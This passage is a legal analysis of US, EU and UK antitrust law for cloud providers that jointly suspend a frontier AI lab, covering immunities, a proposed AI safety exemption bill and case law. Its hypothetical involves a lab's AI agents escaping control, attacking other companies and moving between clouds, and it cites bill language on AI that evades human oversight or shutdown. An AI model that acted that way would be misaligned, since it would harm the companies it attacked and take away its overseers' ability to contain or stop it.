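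A joint halt of an AI lab would fail this test today. The Commerce Department can restrict exports, as it did when it barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, but no federal agency supervises agreements between cloud providers to suspend customers. Even heavy regulation might not be enough. In *Trinko*, the Supreme Court refused to find that telecommunications law had displaced the Sherman Act, because Congress had expressly preserved antitrust claims.

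If Congress created a regulator for frontier AI, courts might eventually infer some antitrust immunity for conduct the regulator supervised. Providers could not know the extent of that immunity until someone sued them, but Congress could remove the uncertainty by stating in the law how antitrust rules apply.

### Orders and informal requests

An official who fears a dangerous model might call several providers and ask them to suspend service to the lab. The providers would probably take the request seriously and might assume that complying is legal, but that assumption would be risky.

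*United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) is the main warning against relying on informal government approval. Major oil companies had bought up surplus gasoline to support its price, and they argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court held that the officials' tacit approval gave the companies no immunity, because Congress had set out a formal procedure for obtaining it and the companies had not used it. Section 708 is a similar procedure, so a lab could argue that providers who acted on only a telephone call from officials had bypassed the route Congress created.

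A binding order puts providers in a much stronger position because it leaves them no choice. In *Interamerican Refining v. Texaco Maracaibo* (1970), a refinery sued several oil companies for boycotting it. The companies had stopped supplying it with oil at the same time, but a federal trial court accepted their defense that Venezuela's government had forbidden the sales.

In *Name.Space v. Network Solutions* (2000), a federal appeals court found Network Solutions immune from antitrust liability because the government had compelled its conduct. Network Solutions ran the master list of internet domains under an agreement with the federal government. Another company asked it to add new endings to compete with .com, and it refused after the government told it not to add any. The court declined to extend immunity to every company working under a government contract, so compute providers would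 need to point to a government instruction about the particular halt.

The Defense Production Act protects companies from damages and penalties for the results of obeying an order issued under it, even if a court later finds the order invalid. The Act's expiry clause does not cover this protection, but it does cover the president's main powers to issue such orders. A telephone call or public statement would not normally count as an order.

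Informal government requests have sometimes helped companies defend against contract claims. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), an aircraft maker delivered airliners late because officials had asked it to put production for the Vietnam War first. A federal appeals court held that informal requests could excuse the delay, since the government had formal powers to back them. A provider could use this decision if the lab sued it for breach of contract, especially if the official who requested the halt could have ordered it and had made that clear. The decision would be less useful against an antitrust claim that competing providers had agreed with one another.

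An official's request can even become evidence of such an agreement. If the official tells C that B will suspend the lab only if C does, and carries C's answer back to B, the official acts much as Toys "R" Us did among the toy makers. Separate written orders avoid this problem because each provider has its own reason to halt and needs no assurance from a competitor.

### Letters and guidelines from the agencies

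Companies can ask the Justice Department whether it intends to challenge something they plan to do. The department answers with a business review letter, which describes only its current intentions, based on the facts the companies have given it. The department can change its mind, although it has had a policy of not bringing criminal charges against companies that disclosed everything. That policy would remove much of executives' fear of prison for taking part in a halt.

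The letter would not stop a lab from suing. According to Mondaq, agency guidance governs only the agencies' own enforcement, though courts may find it persuasive in private cases. State attorneys general can also disagree with it. The procedure covers proposed conduct, so providers would need to submit their plan before using it.

Business reviews usually take months. In March 2020, the department and the FTC promised to answer questions about COVID-19 projects within seven days of receiving all the information they needed. In April, the department used this procedure to clear five medical supply distributors that were working with the government to get protective equipment to hospitals. The distributors wanted to increase supply, so their request was easier to approve than a plan to cut off a customer would be.

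In April 2014 the department and the FTC also published a joint statement on cybersecurity, which remains available to companies. It treats the sharing of technical threat data as unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if companies leave out prices, costs and business plans. Later that year the department told CyberPoint, a security company, that it did not intend to challenge a platform on which members would share data about cyberattacks. The joint statement would support A's warning to B and C, but it does not cover an agreement to suspend the source of the attack.

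Until December 2024, companies also had general guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which the agencies had issued in 2000. The guidelines explained how the agencies would apply the rule of reason to joint projects, and included a "safety zone" for many collaborations whose members together had no more than 20 percent of the market. The safety zone would not have helped the largest providers, because it excluded agreements that were illegal per se and Amazon alone had more than 20 percent of cloud spending.

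The agencies withdrew the guidelines because they considered them outdated. Felstead notes that Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chair, dissented. In February 2026 the agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidance on collaboration. According to Mondaq, the Justice Department was reportedly considering guidance on AI safety in the autumn. The agencies do not appear to have issued new guidelines by the start of December 2026.

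New guidelines could still make providers more willing to share warnings and test systems together. The agencies could also use them to explain how they would treat a short suspension during an attack. But an agency cannot create an exemption that Congress has not enacted, and the lab, which is the plaintiff that providers have most reason to fear, could still sue.

### Comparison of the available tools

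| Tool | Who can use it | Speed | Does it cover the halt itself? | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | Any private companies sharing threat data or assistance | Immediate | Probably not, because the Act does not permit boycotts | Until December 11, unless Congress extends it |
| Defense Production Act, Section 708 | Companies in an agreement that the government starts, approves and supervises | Months to prepare, possibly hours to use | Yes, if the halt is within the approved agreement | Yes, with no expiry date |
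| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Members of a joint research or production venture | Notice within 90 days of signing for single damages | Almost certainly not | Yes |
| Petitioning (Noerr-Pennington) | Anyone making a genuine request to government | Immediate | No, only the request and the government action that follows | Yes |
| State-action immunity | Companies acting under a supervised state policy | Requires a state program | Possibly, but no suitable program appears to exist | Yes, as a doctrine |
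| Implied immunity (Credit Suisse) | Companies whose conduct a federal regulator supervises | Requires a regulator with power over the conduct | Not today | Yes, as a doctrine |
| Government order | Providers that receive a binding order | As fast as an agency with the legal power can issue it | Yes, for what the order requires | Depends on the statute behind the order |
| Informal official request | Nobody can rely on it for antitrust immunity | Immediate | No | Not applicable |
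| Business review letter | Companies that submit a plan in advance | Usually months | It can, but it binds neither the lab nor the states | Yes |
| 2014 cybersecurity statement | Companies sharing technical threat data | Immediate | No | Yes, as guidance |
| Collaboration guidelines of 2000 | Nobody | Not applicable | No | No, withdrawn in December 2024 |

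## The proposed AI exemption and the case against it

No existing exemption would reliably protect providers that halted a lab together at short notice. Congress could create one, and a bill before it since July 2026 would exempt some agreements to limit AI. The idea drew much more attention in September, when Dario Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver for AI labs.

### Amodei's request and OpenAI's reply

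In his September essay, Amodei wrote that the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as The Indian Express reports. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026), Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, describes this as a request for permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. But in a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, Amodei called regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective way to slow development, because it also covers companies that refuse to cooperate.

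Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, replied that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, and that he did not see why the companies needed a waiver to talk about it. He and Amodei may disagree less than it seems, because discussing safety research carries much less antitrust risk than discussing how fast each company will develop its next model.

*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October 7, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. That is a much larger request than permission to talk to each other.

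Amodei and Lehane were talking about labs, not compute providers. The bill in Congress, however, is broad enough to include providers.

### The Schiff-Banks bill

Senators Adam Schiff (D-CA) and Jim Banks (R-IN) introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on July 23. Their main concern was distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities cheaply. In its summary, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), Schiff's office accuses Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges from Anthropic's models. Banks presented the bill in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) as a defense against Chinese espionage.

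Ten days earlier, the two senators had proposed a narrower version as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The amendment (Congressional Record, 2026) would have protected companies that exchanged information to coordinate a delay. The July 23 bill also protects the agreement to delay. Providers would need that change because discussing a delay is of little use if it is still illegal to carry out what they discussed.

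**Covered risks.** The exemption applies only to a "covered artificial intelligence security risk". The bill's definition covers AI that China, Russia, North Korea or Iran could steal, copy or use in a way that seriously threatens national security. It also covers AI that could substantially help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon, and AI that could seriously disrupt critical infrastructure.

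Another category is AI that could substantially reduce people's ability to oversee, contain, disable or shut it down. The list ends with AI that could improve itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of these harms, and AI vulnerable to unauthorised access with similar results.

Because the definition refers to potential harm, companies could act before an attack. It also covers AI during training, so unlike the 2015 cybersecurity Act, it would include a training run that might produce a model able to help design a pathogen.

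**Protected conduct.** The bill would let two or more companies exchange information or assistance about a covered risk. It would also let them agree to reduce such a risk by delaying or limiting the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI. Testing can itself be dangerous, as the attack on Hugging Face began during a test of OpenAI's agents.

**Internal controls.** A company that receives information or assistance keeps the exemption only if it uses what it receives for security and has reasonable controls against other uses. If provider B sent Google evidence about a dangerous Anthropic model, Google would need to keep that evidence away from the people who develop and sell Gemini. Setting up those controls before an emergency would be safer.

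Before companies begin a joint delay or limitation, they must send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice that describes the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. The bill sets no waiting period and does not require the department's approval. The department must keep the notice from the public and may use it only to decide whether to seek an injunction and, if so, to pursue one.

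**Exclusive purpose and burden of proof.** The companies must have acted only to reduce a covered risk, although the bill allows an "insubstantial part" of the action to have another purpose. If somebody sues them, they must prove it is more likely than not that they acted in good faith and for the permitted purpose, which is the usual standard in civil cases.

**Injunctions.** The attorney general can ask a court to stop conduct that violates antitrust law if the companies can't prove the required purpose. Even if they prove it, a court may stop the conduct if the attorney general shows that it is reasonably likely to increase covered risks overall. For example, a halt might drive a lab to a less secure cloud. Private plaintiffs can still sue over conduct that the bill does not exempt.

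### The bill's prospects

The House companion bill, H.R. 9914, has nine sponsors from both parties (U.S. House, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, 2026). It went to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced. In late August, the bill tracker FastDemocracy (2026) still listed that referral as the last action, and neither chamber appears to have voted on the bill since.

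The defense bill offered a quicker route because Congress passes one nearly every year. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow AI exemption in the bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations. The exemption may not survive in the final text. As of November 17, Congress still had to negotiate and pass the bill, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

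Any bill that has not passed by early January 2027 will expire with the current Congress, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control the House by at least 259 seats to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Two of the four main sponsors will be in the majority, but the new committee chairs have mostly promised investigations of technology companies.

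A new law would normally also need President Trump's signature. In September he dismissed the labs' calls for a slowdown and called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A bill against Chinese distillation might still appeal to him, especially as part of a larger defense package.

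### Would it cover a joint halt?

The exemption would probably cover compute providers. It applies to any two or more "non-Federal entities", a term from the 2015 cybersecurity Act that includes private companies generally. The bill also does not require that the AI being limited belong to the companies limiting it. If providers A and B suspend a lab's accounts, they limit the lab's use and training of AI, which fits the wording.

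The lab would object that Congress meant to protect developers that restrained themselves. It could point out that the sponsors' announcements discussed labs and foreign theft, not cloud providers cutting off customers. It could also note that courts read antitrust exemptions narrowly. Those arguments are reasonable, but the plain text would favor the providers.

The bill's treatment of boycotts also helps the providers. The Senate text states that the protection for sharing information and assistance does not permit price fixing, market allocation, monopolisation or boycotts, but it places no such limit on agreements to delay or restrict AI. In *Russello v. United States* (1983), the Supreme Court said that courts generally presume Congress acts on purpose when it includes words in one part of a law and omits them from another. A court could therefore conclude that the bill allows a boycott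 that has a genuine safety purpose and complies with the notice rule.

If the hypothetical lab had lost control of agents that were attacking other companies, the situation would fit the category on reduced ability to contain or disable AI. A lab that fully controls a dangerous model but refuses to stop training it is harder to fit, because nobody has lost the ability to shut the model down. The refusal itself is not a covered risk, so the providers would have to show that the model could help build a weapon, disrupt critical infrastructure or improve itself dangerously.

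| What A, B and C agree to do | Would the exemption apply? | Likely main dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the lab for 72 hours while its agents attack other companies | Probably, if they send notice first | Whether they acted before sending the notice |
| Halt a lab that controls its model but refuses to stop a training run | Only if the model poses another covered risk | What the model could do |
| Cap the size of every lab's training cluster, with no end date | Possibly | Whether safety was the exclusive purpose |
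| Halt the lab until it agrees to pay more | No | None, since the purpose is commercial |

The bill is broad enough to allow the training cap, which a court would probably hold illegal per se under current law. The providers would have to sincerely want to reduce a covered risk and give notice, but they would not have to show that the cap was necessary, that a smaller restriction would not work, or that the danger was immediate. The attorney general could object that the cap increased AI risks, but not that it was much wider than necessary.

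### Notice in an emergency

Providers could send the required notice quickly, since an email would count as written notice. OpenAI's responders had hours to send one in July before they began stopping the test runs. Describing the specific risk would be harder early in an attack, when providers may know as little about its source as Hugging Face did.

In the hypothetical attack, A needs no exemption to halt the lab alone on Monday. After A and C reach their understanding on Tuesday evening, they would have to notify the department before C closed the lab's accounts. If they sent the notice an hour after C acted, the exemption would not cover them. All three would probably need to give separate notice of Friday's agreement on when to restore service, because its scope is different.

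Providers could agree on a plan and draft a notice in advance. A general plan might not describe a specific risk, so they would still need to add the facts when they used it. The lab might not see the notice until it sued. Meetings under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act are normally open, which gives outsiders more opportunity to object.

The notice would also prove that the providers had an agreement, because they would have admitted it in writing. If a court later rejected their defense, the halt would not automatically be illegal, but they would have to defend it under ordinary antitrust law.

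### Proving a single purpose

Google, Amazon and Microsoft would find the exclusive-purpose test especially hard to meet because they all offer AI models and own shares in labs. Under the bill, the exemption depends on why a company acted, so Google would not lose it merely because Gemini gained users. Google would lose it if internal messages showed that gaining users was a substantial reason for the halt.

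The test could also penalise providers for having ordinary business reasons. Under the rule of reason, they would want to show that the halt protected their machines and made their cloud more attractive to customers. Under the bill, the lab could use the same evidence to argue that the providers had a commercial purpose. The providers could answer that protecting customers from the attack was part of reducing the risk. That answer is convincing if customers were under attack, but less so if a provider was worried mainly about its reputation.

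Because the companies have to prove their purpose, they could rarely use the exemption to get a lawsuit dismissed at the start. The lab would normally obtain their internal messages first. A provider might therefore spend years in court even if it eventually won.

### State law and contracts

The bill takes its definition of antitrust laws from the 2015 cybersecurity Act, which includes state antitrust laws that are consistent with federal ones. It treats a state law as consistent to the extent that it does not conflict with federal law. A court would probably apply the exemption to a claim under California's Cartwright Act that closely resembled a Sherman Act claim.

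The exemption would be less certain to cover a stricter state law. If a court thought such a law conflicted with federal law, the definition would exclude it and the exemption would not directly apply. The providers would then have to argue that federal law overrode the state law. As with Section 708, subscribers might still sue under state consumer protection laws.

If the providers completely halted the hypothetical lab for three days, the exemption could remove an antitrust claim worth about $592 million after damages are tripled. The lab could still sue for breach of contract because the bill, unlike Section 708, does not excuse a breach.

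### Entrenchment and cartels

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, said in September that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He thought the regulation would make it harder for new competitors to enter the market and the exemption would add to the danger. He called the combination "moat-digging", according to Mondaq. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Trump had made almost the opposite objection the day before, asking when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them.

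The bill's supporters can answer that it imposes no new regulation and does not require smaller companies to join anything. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* adds that the bill would protect startups as well as large labs. The article makes the fullest case for the bill, but its writers are not neutral. They disclose that they had developed an earlier proposal and advised the bill's sponsors.

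That answer works better for labs that limit themselves than for providers that limit others. A few large clouds could use the exemption to cut off a new lab that had not agreed to any limits and had no model of its own to bargain with. Congress could bar providers with competing models from joining a halt, but this would exclude the three largest clouds and might leave too little computing capacity under the agreement to halt a lab. A more practical rule might require providers with competing models to apply the same test to their own models.

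Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies" write the rules for AI behind an antitrust waiver. Cohere competes with the large labs, so he has an interest in the outcome, but his objection applies strongly to compute providers, because providers that agreed on when to suspend labs would in effect write rules for every lab that rented from them.

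The American Conservative argued that Amodei's proposals would produce an AI cartel and that heavy regulation would crush new companies. It also questioned the independence of the outside evaluators Amodei favors, alleging financial and family ties to Anthropic. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) similarly accused labs of wanting antitrust law suspended only so they can "form a cartel". From a different political direction, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the exemption request "a ruse" and proposed another structure for safety talks.

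The bill offers some protection against a cartel. Companies that used safety as an excuse to raise prices would fail the purpose test and still face triple damages. But the test would not stop sincere people from agreeing on a needlessly wide restriction, and companies that profit from a restriction may sincerely overestimate the danger. A short time limit and a requirement that the companies use the least restrictive workable measure would deal with much of this problem. Both would fit a 72-hour halt but be hard to combine with an open-ended cap on training.

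### Whether present law is enough

Several current and former officials think an exemption is unnecessary. Lina Khan, who led the FTC before Ferguson, argued that existing laws deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products". Jonathan Kanter said AI companies don't need to coordinate to deliver safe products. Stanley Woodward, who was in charge of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in September, invited labs to bring their concerns to the department and promised them a meeting. Miller also thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests.

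Khan and Kanter's case is strong for a lab's own products. A lab can delay an unsafe model without consulting anybody, and it can face penalties under product law if it doesn't. Their arguments apply less well to a compute provider that can't stop a lab's mass service by itself. A lawsuit over a defective product would also come far too late to stop an attack.

Woodward's offer could reassure providers about a federal prosecution, but it would not prevent private suits, which federal officials cannot waive. The subscribers' suit against four labs came six days after the executives' public statements. State attorneys general can also disagree with federal officials, and several have done so in recent merger cases, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Antitrust Division Defers to State Attorneys General*.

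There is some evidence that this risk discourages cooperation. Chris Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group that includes Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Just Security quotes his testimony that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and, because of antitrust concerns, had not discussed how to counter it.

The evidence is not conclusive, because companies that don't want to help a competitor can use antitrust law as an excuse. Just Security considers antitrust fears a central reason why companies don't cooperate more, but accepts that commercial pressure and personal rivalries also play a part. Lehane's account of several weeks of talks suggests that companies can cooperate under present law if they want to. But talks are easier to defend than a joint halt, so his account is weak evidence of whether providers would risk one.

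An exemption could change the decision of the two providers in the earlier example. If both halted, each gained 4 units before legal costs, while a provider that kept supplying when the other halted gained 2. If a joint halt carries an expected legal cost of 3 units for each provider, halting together leaves each with 1, less than the 2 it would gain by supplying while the other halts. If an exemption reduces that cost to 1 unit, halting together leaves each with 3, and neither gains by breaking the agreement.

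Critics worry because an exemption also reduces the legal risk of mistaken or self-interested halts, and providers may misjudge how much harm a halt would prevent.

### Guidance instead of an exemption

In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts about AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. The Chamber reports in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) that most respondents opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. It quotes their answers anonymously.

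Some respondents thought ordinary antitrust principles were sufficient. One accepted that fear of legal risk might discourage useful cooperation but still saw little reason to fill the law with special exceptions. This respondent suggested that a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety. Another preferred that the government regulate AI before products reach the market. A third pointed to industries that had used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Only one quoted respondent was clearly open to an exemption, and would have accepted guidance instead.

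The respondents who preferred guidance to a statute argued that agencies can change guidance more easily as technology develops. This is an advantage in AI, where a law could be out of date within a year. Congress could get some of the same flexibility by giving an exemption an expiry date, but expiry dates can also create uncertainty, as the repeated lapses of the 2015 cybersecurity Act show.

Guidance has the same weakness as Woodward's offer, because it leaves private plaintiffs free to sue. Just Security notes that the agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity left enough doubt that Congress passed the Cybersecurity Act 20 months later.

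One respondent's more fundamental concern was that if agencies could excuse harm to competition because an agreement made people safer, companies might soon ask them to do the same for many other social goals. The respondent also thought that *Professional Engineers* arguably prevents this kind of balancing and that agencies lack the expertise for it. These are good reasons for courts and agencies not to invent a safety exception. But if they can't weigh safety against competition, only Congress can decide that a dangerous AI system sometimes justifies a joint halt.

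## European Union and United Kingdom law

The exemption before Congress would change only US law. Frontier labs also sell to customers in Europe, so providers that agreed in the United States to halt a lab could still face enforcement in the European Union or the United Kingdom.

### Agreements made outside Europe

In *Ahlström v Commission* (1988), known as *Wood Pulp*, producers from outside Europe had allegedly coordinated the prices they charged European buyers. The Court of Justice, now the EU's highest court, held that European competition law applied because the producers had carried out their agreement in Europe, regardless of where they had made it. Some of the American producers belonged to an export association that a US statute exempted from US antitrust law. The Court noted that the statute permitted such agreements but did not require them, so the companies could have obeyed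 both laws. By the same reasoning, a new American exemption would not protect compute providers from European competition law.

In *Intel v Commission* (2017), the Court confirmed that EU law also covers conduct abroad that has immediate, substantial and foreseeable effects in the EU. A halt that took a lab's chatbot offline worldwide would easily qualify. Interrupting an internal training run in Texas would qualify less clearly, because Europeans would notice the effect only later, when a model was released late or not released at all.

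After leaving the EU, the UK kept very similar rules in its Competition Act 1998. Since January 2025, the Act's ban on anticompetitive agreements has also covered agreements made and carried out abroad if they are likely to have an immediate, substantial and foreseeable effect on UK trade.

The EU and the UK can each fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, though most fines are far lower. A lab can also sue in national courts, but it can recover only its actual loss and interest. The invented lab lost $197 million in profit from the complete three-day halt. If a quarter of that loss came from the EU, its European claim would be about $49 million, compared with $592 million in the United States, where damages are tripled.

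### Object, effect and the Slovak banks

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that may affect trade between member states and that restrict competition by their object or effect. It expressly mentions agreements that limit production or technical development. An agreement restricts competition by object if it is harmful enough by nature that an authority need not prove its effects. Otherwise, the authority must compare what happened under the agreement with what would have happened without it.

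Article 101 also covers concerted practices, in which competitors knowingly cooperate without reaching an agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) notes that a senior Commission official emphasised this point in March when discussing pricing algorithms. If a company receives a competitor's confidential plans and stays in the market, EU courts presume it took them into account unless it shows otherwise, for example by publicly distancing itself. In the hypothetical attack, provider B halted the lab after A privately told it that A had already done so. B would therefore be somewhat more exposed in Europe than in the United States, although A's message concerned an attack and a step already taken rather than a future plan.

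The European case closest to a joint halt involved bank accounts. Akcenta, a Czech company, exchanged foreign currency for business customers and needed accounts at Slovak banks to do so. Three large banks that saw the company as a competitor discussed Akcenta, closed its accounts and agreed not to open new ones. Slovakia's competition authority fined them. One bank argued that Akcenta had been operating in Slovakia without the necessary licence.

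In *Slovenská sporiteľňa* (2013), the Court of Justice held that banks had restricted competition by object when they agreed to close the accounts of Akcenta, a competitor, and that Akcenta's alleged lack of a licence made no difference. The banks should have reported any suspected breach to the authorities instead of removing Akcenta from the market themselves. Google and Microsoft would be in a similar position if they agreed to close the accounts of a lab whose models compete with theirs.

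### The four conditions of Article 101(3)

EU law has no exact equivalent of the American per se rule, because even a restriction by object is lawful if it meets the four conditions of Article 101(3). The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. Consumers must receive a fair share of the benefit. Each restriction must be indispensable, and the companies must not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned. The companies must prove that their agreement meets these conditions. They normally have to assess it themselves, because they can no longer notify it to the Commission for an exemption.

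Authorities seldom accept this defense for a restriction by object, but they have accepted it for an agreement to stop selling a product. In 1999 the Commission exempted an agreement among washing-machine manufacturers and importers, which together had more than 95 percent of European sales, to stop making or importing the least energy-efficient machines. The Commission estimated that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of the more efficient machines. Buyers would recover that cost through lower electricity bills.

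Preventing an AI disaster would benefit society much more than saving electricity, but the benefit is harder to prove. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), which concern dominant companies but use conditions consistent with Article 101(3), require benefits to be "objective, concrete and verifiable". They give less weight to benefits that are further in the future and harder to predict. This makes it difficult to rely on David Lawrence's argument about expected output, which multiplies an enormous loss by a small, unknown probability. The Commission also generally requires that the consumers who are harmed receive enough of the benefit to compensate them.

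### Public-interest aims

Some restrictions fall outside Article 101 because they serve a legitimate public aim. In *Wouters* (2002), the Dutch bar had forbidden lawyers to form partnerships with accountants. The Court accepted that this restricted competition but found no violation, because the bar could reasonably consider the rule necessary for lawyers' independence and duty of confidentiality. The Court applied the same reasoning to sport in *Meca-Medina* (2006), when two long-distance swimmers challenged their suspension for doping. Fair competition and athletes' health justified the anti-doping rules, as long as the limits and penalties were proportionate.

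The Court restricted this approach in three rulings on December 21, 2023. *European Superleague* concerned rules that let football's governing bodies block rival competitions. In *International Skating Union*, skaters faced severe penalties for entering unauthorised events, and *Royal Antwerp* concerned quotas for locally trained footballers. The Court said that the *Wouters* approach does not apply to conduct that by its very nature harms competition. Such conduct must satisfy Article 101(3) instead. UK courts don't have to follow the 2023 rulings, so providers might have slightly more room to rely on *Wouters* there.

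Providers therefore cannot rely on *Wouters* if their agreement is a restriction by object. Even if it is not, they would be asking a court to extend *Wouters*. The bar and the sports bodies made general rules for their members and had recognised responsibilities for them. Three cloud companies that suspend one customer have no comparable role.

### The 72-hour halt in Europe

Suppose again that A, B and C agree to suspend the invented lab for 72 hours because its agents are attacking other companies and moving between clouds. The Slovak case gives the lab a strong argument that the agreement is a restriction by object. The providers would answer that the banks closed a competitor's accounts indefinitely to protect their business, whereas their own suspension briefly cut off the source of an attack. This answer might succeed, because courts consider an agreement's aims and context as well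 as its wording. If it did, the lab or the authority would have to prove effects on competition, which would be difficult for a three-day halt.

If the providers lost that argument, they would rely on Article 101(3). The table compares the halt with the open-ended cap on the size of training clusters.

| Condition | 72-hour halt during an attack | Open-ended cap on training |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement or progress | Probably met, because customers get a more secure cloud | Hard to prove, because it depends on a future danger |
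| Fair share for consumers | Probably met if cloud customers were under attack | Doubtful, because users of every capped lab lose better models |
| Indispensable restriction | The main dispute | Doubtful, because targeted safety measures may be enough |
| Competition survives | Yes, because other labs keep operating | Doubtful if most labs have to rent their machines |

The parties would dispute indispensability much as they would in an American court, arguing over whether the providers had to act together and whether they had to suspend all of the lab's work. The lab could also argue that the providers should have complained to the authorities, as the Court told the Slovak banks. The providers' best answer is that no authority could have stopped the attack within hours. They could no longer rely on that answer if they extended the halt for weeks without asking an authority to take over.

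### The car-emissions decision

In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding on technology for cleaning diesel exhaust. Daimler, the third member, was not fined because it had revealed the cartel to the Commission. The technology injects a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove harmful nitrogen oxides. Cars that use more AdBlue can run cleaner, but they need bigger tanks or more frequent refills.

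Engineers from the companies met regularly for more than five years. They agreed on AdBlue tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills, and they exchanged information about expected consumption. According to the Commission, each company could therefore be confident that the others would not clean their exhaust better than the law required, although all of them had the technology to do so. The Commission had never before found a cartel based only on limits to technical development, without price fixing or market sharing, and it reduced the fines partly for that reason.

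The Commission accepted some of the cooperation. It told the carmakers that they could standardise the opening through which drivers add AdBlue, discuss quality standards for the fluid and jointly develop software for dosing it.

By the same reasoning, AI labs could probably agree on a minimum safety test, especially if they published it and let newcomers use it. They could not agree to do no more than pass it. They should also avoid telling one another how far each plans to exceed the minimum, because that could remove the pressure to do better. Providers could likewise share a method for detecting escaped agents.

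A pause agreement is harder to compare with the carmakers' agreement, because labs would be slowing capability gains to make their models safer. But labs also compete on capability, and Article 101 expressly covers limits on technical development. In *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, the competition lawyer Huijts distinguishes safety cooperation from coordination meant to limit output or protect established companies. Huijts thinks carefully structured talks on common safety standards may be lawful if they do not keep new companies out or stop them growing.

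### When a dominant provider must supply

Article 102 prohibits a dominant company from abusing its position, even if it acts alone. According to Dechert's *‘Abuse Of Dominance’ Guidelines Adopted* (2026), the Commission normally treats a lasting market share of 50 percent or more as evidence of dominance and considers dominance unlikely below 40 percent. The European Union's *Competition in the Provision of Cloud Computing Services* (2025) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had about 65 percent of the EU cloud market, so each could have less than 40 percent. But a company below 40 percent can still be dominant if customers generally depend on it or its competitors have little spare capacity. A lab could make both arguments while AI chips are scarce.

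*Bronner* (1998) is the classic case on refusal to supply. Oscar Bronner published a small Austrian newspaper and wanted a much larger publisher, Mediaprint, to deliver it through its national home-delivery network. The Court held that Mediaprint would have to deliver the paper only if the network was indispensable to Bronner's business, the refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from his newspaper, and Mediaprint had no objective justification for refusing. The network was not indispensable, because Bronner could use the post, shops and kiosks. A lab that rents from several providers would likewise struggle to show that any one of them was indispensable.

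The Android Auto judgment of February 2025, *Alphabet and Others*, makes *Bronner* less useful to cloud providers. Enel X had an app for finding and booking electric-car charging stations. Google refused to make it work with Android Auto, its system for using phone apps on a car's screen, and the Italian competition authority fined Google about €102 million. The Court of Justice held that the indispensability test does not apply if a dominant company built its platform for other companies to use and not solely for itself. Refusing access can then be an abuse even if the app would be commercially viable without it. Google could still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security or be technically impossible.

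Compute providers build much of their capacity to rent out, so a lab would rely on this judgment. The Commission's guidelines draw the same distinction, reserving the *Bronner* test for something a company developed solely for its own use. They have applied since October 2026, according to Bernitsas' *European Commission Adopts Its First Guidelines On Exclusionary Abuse Of Dominance* (2026). The test would apply to a cluster that Google built only to train Gemini, but not to the TPUs it rents to Anthropic.

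Under the guidelines, a dominant company may also abuse its position by restricting access, for example by disrupting supplies to an existing customer that competes with it and follows normal commercial practice, or by ignoring a contract that limits its freedom to refuse access. The second example matters for labs with long compute contracts, because a wrongful suspension could be an abuse as well as a breach of contract. In the United States, a lab would face the much stricter limits that *Trinko* places on refusal-to-deal claims.

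### Safety as a justification under Article 102

The guidelines accept the security of a company's own services, network safety and product safety as possible justifications. A provider that suspended a lab to stop an attack launched from its machines would have a good defense, but it would have to prove that the suspension was necessary and that no less restrictive measure would have worked. Internal notes from the time would help, since an EU court rejected a safety justification by the drug company AstraZeneca partly because no internal document supported it.

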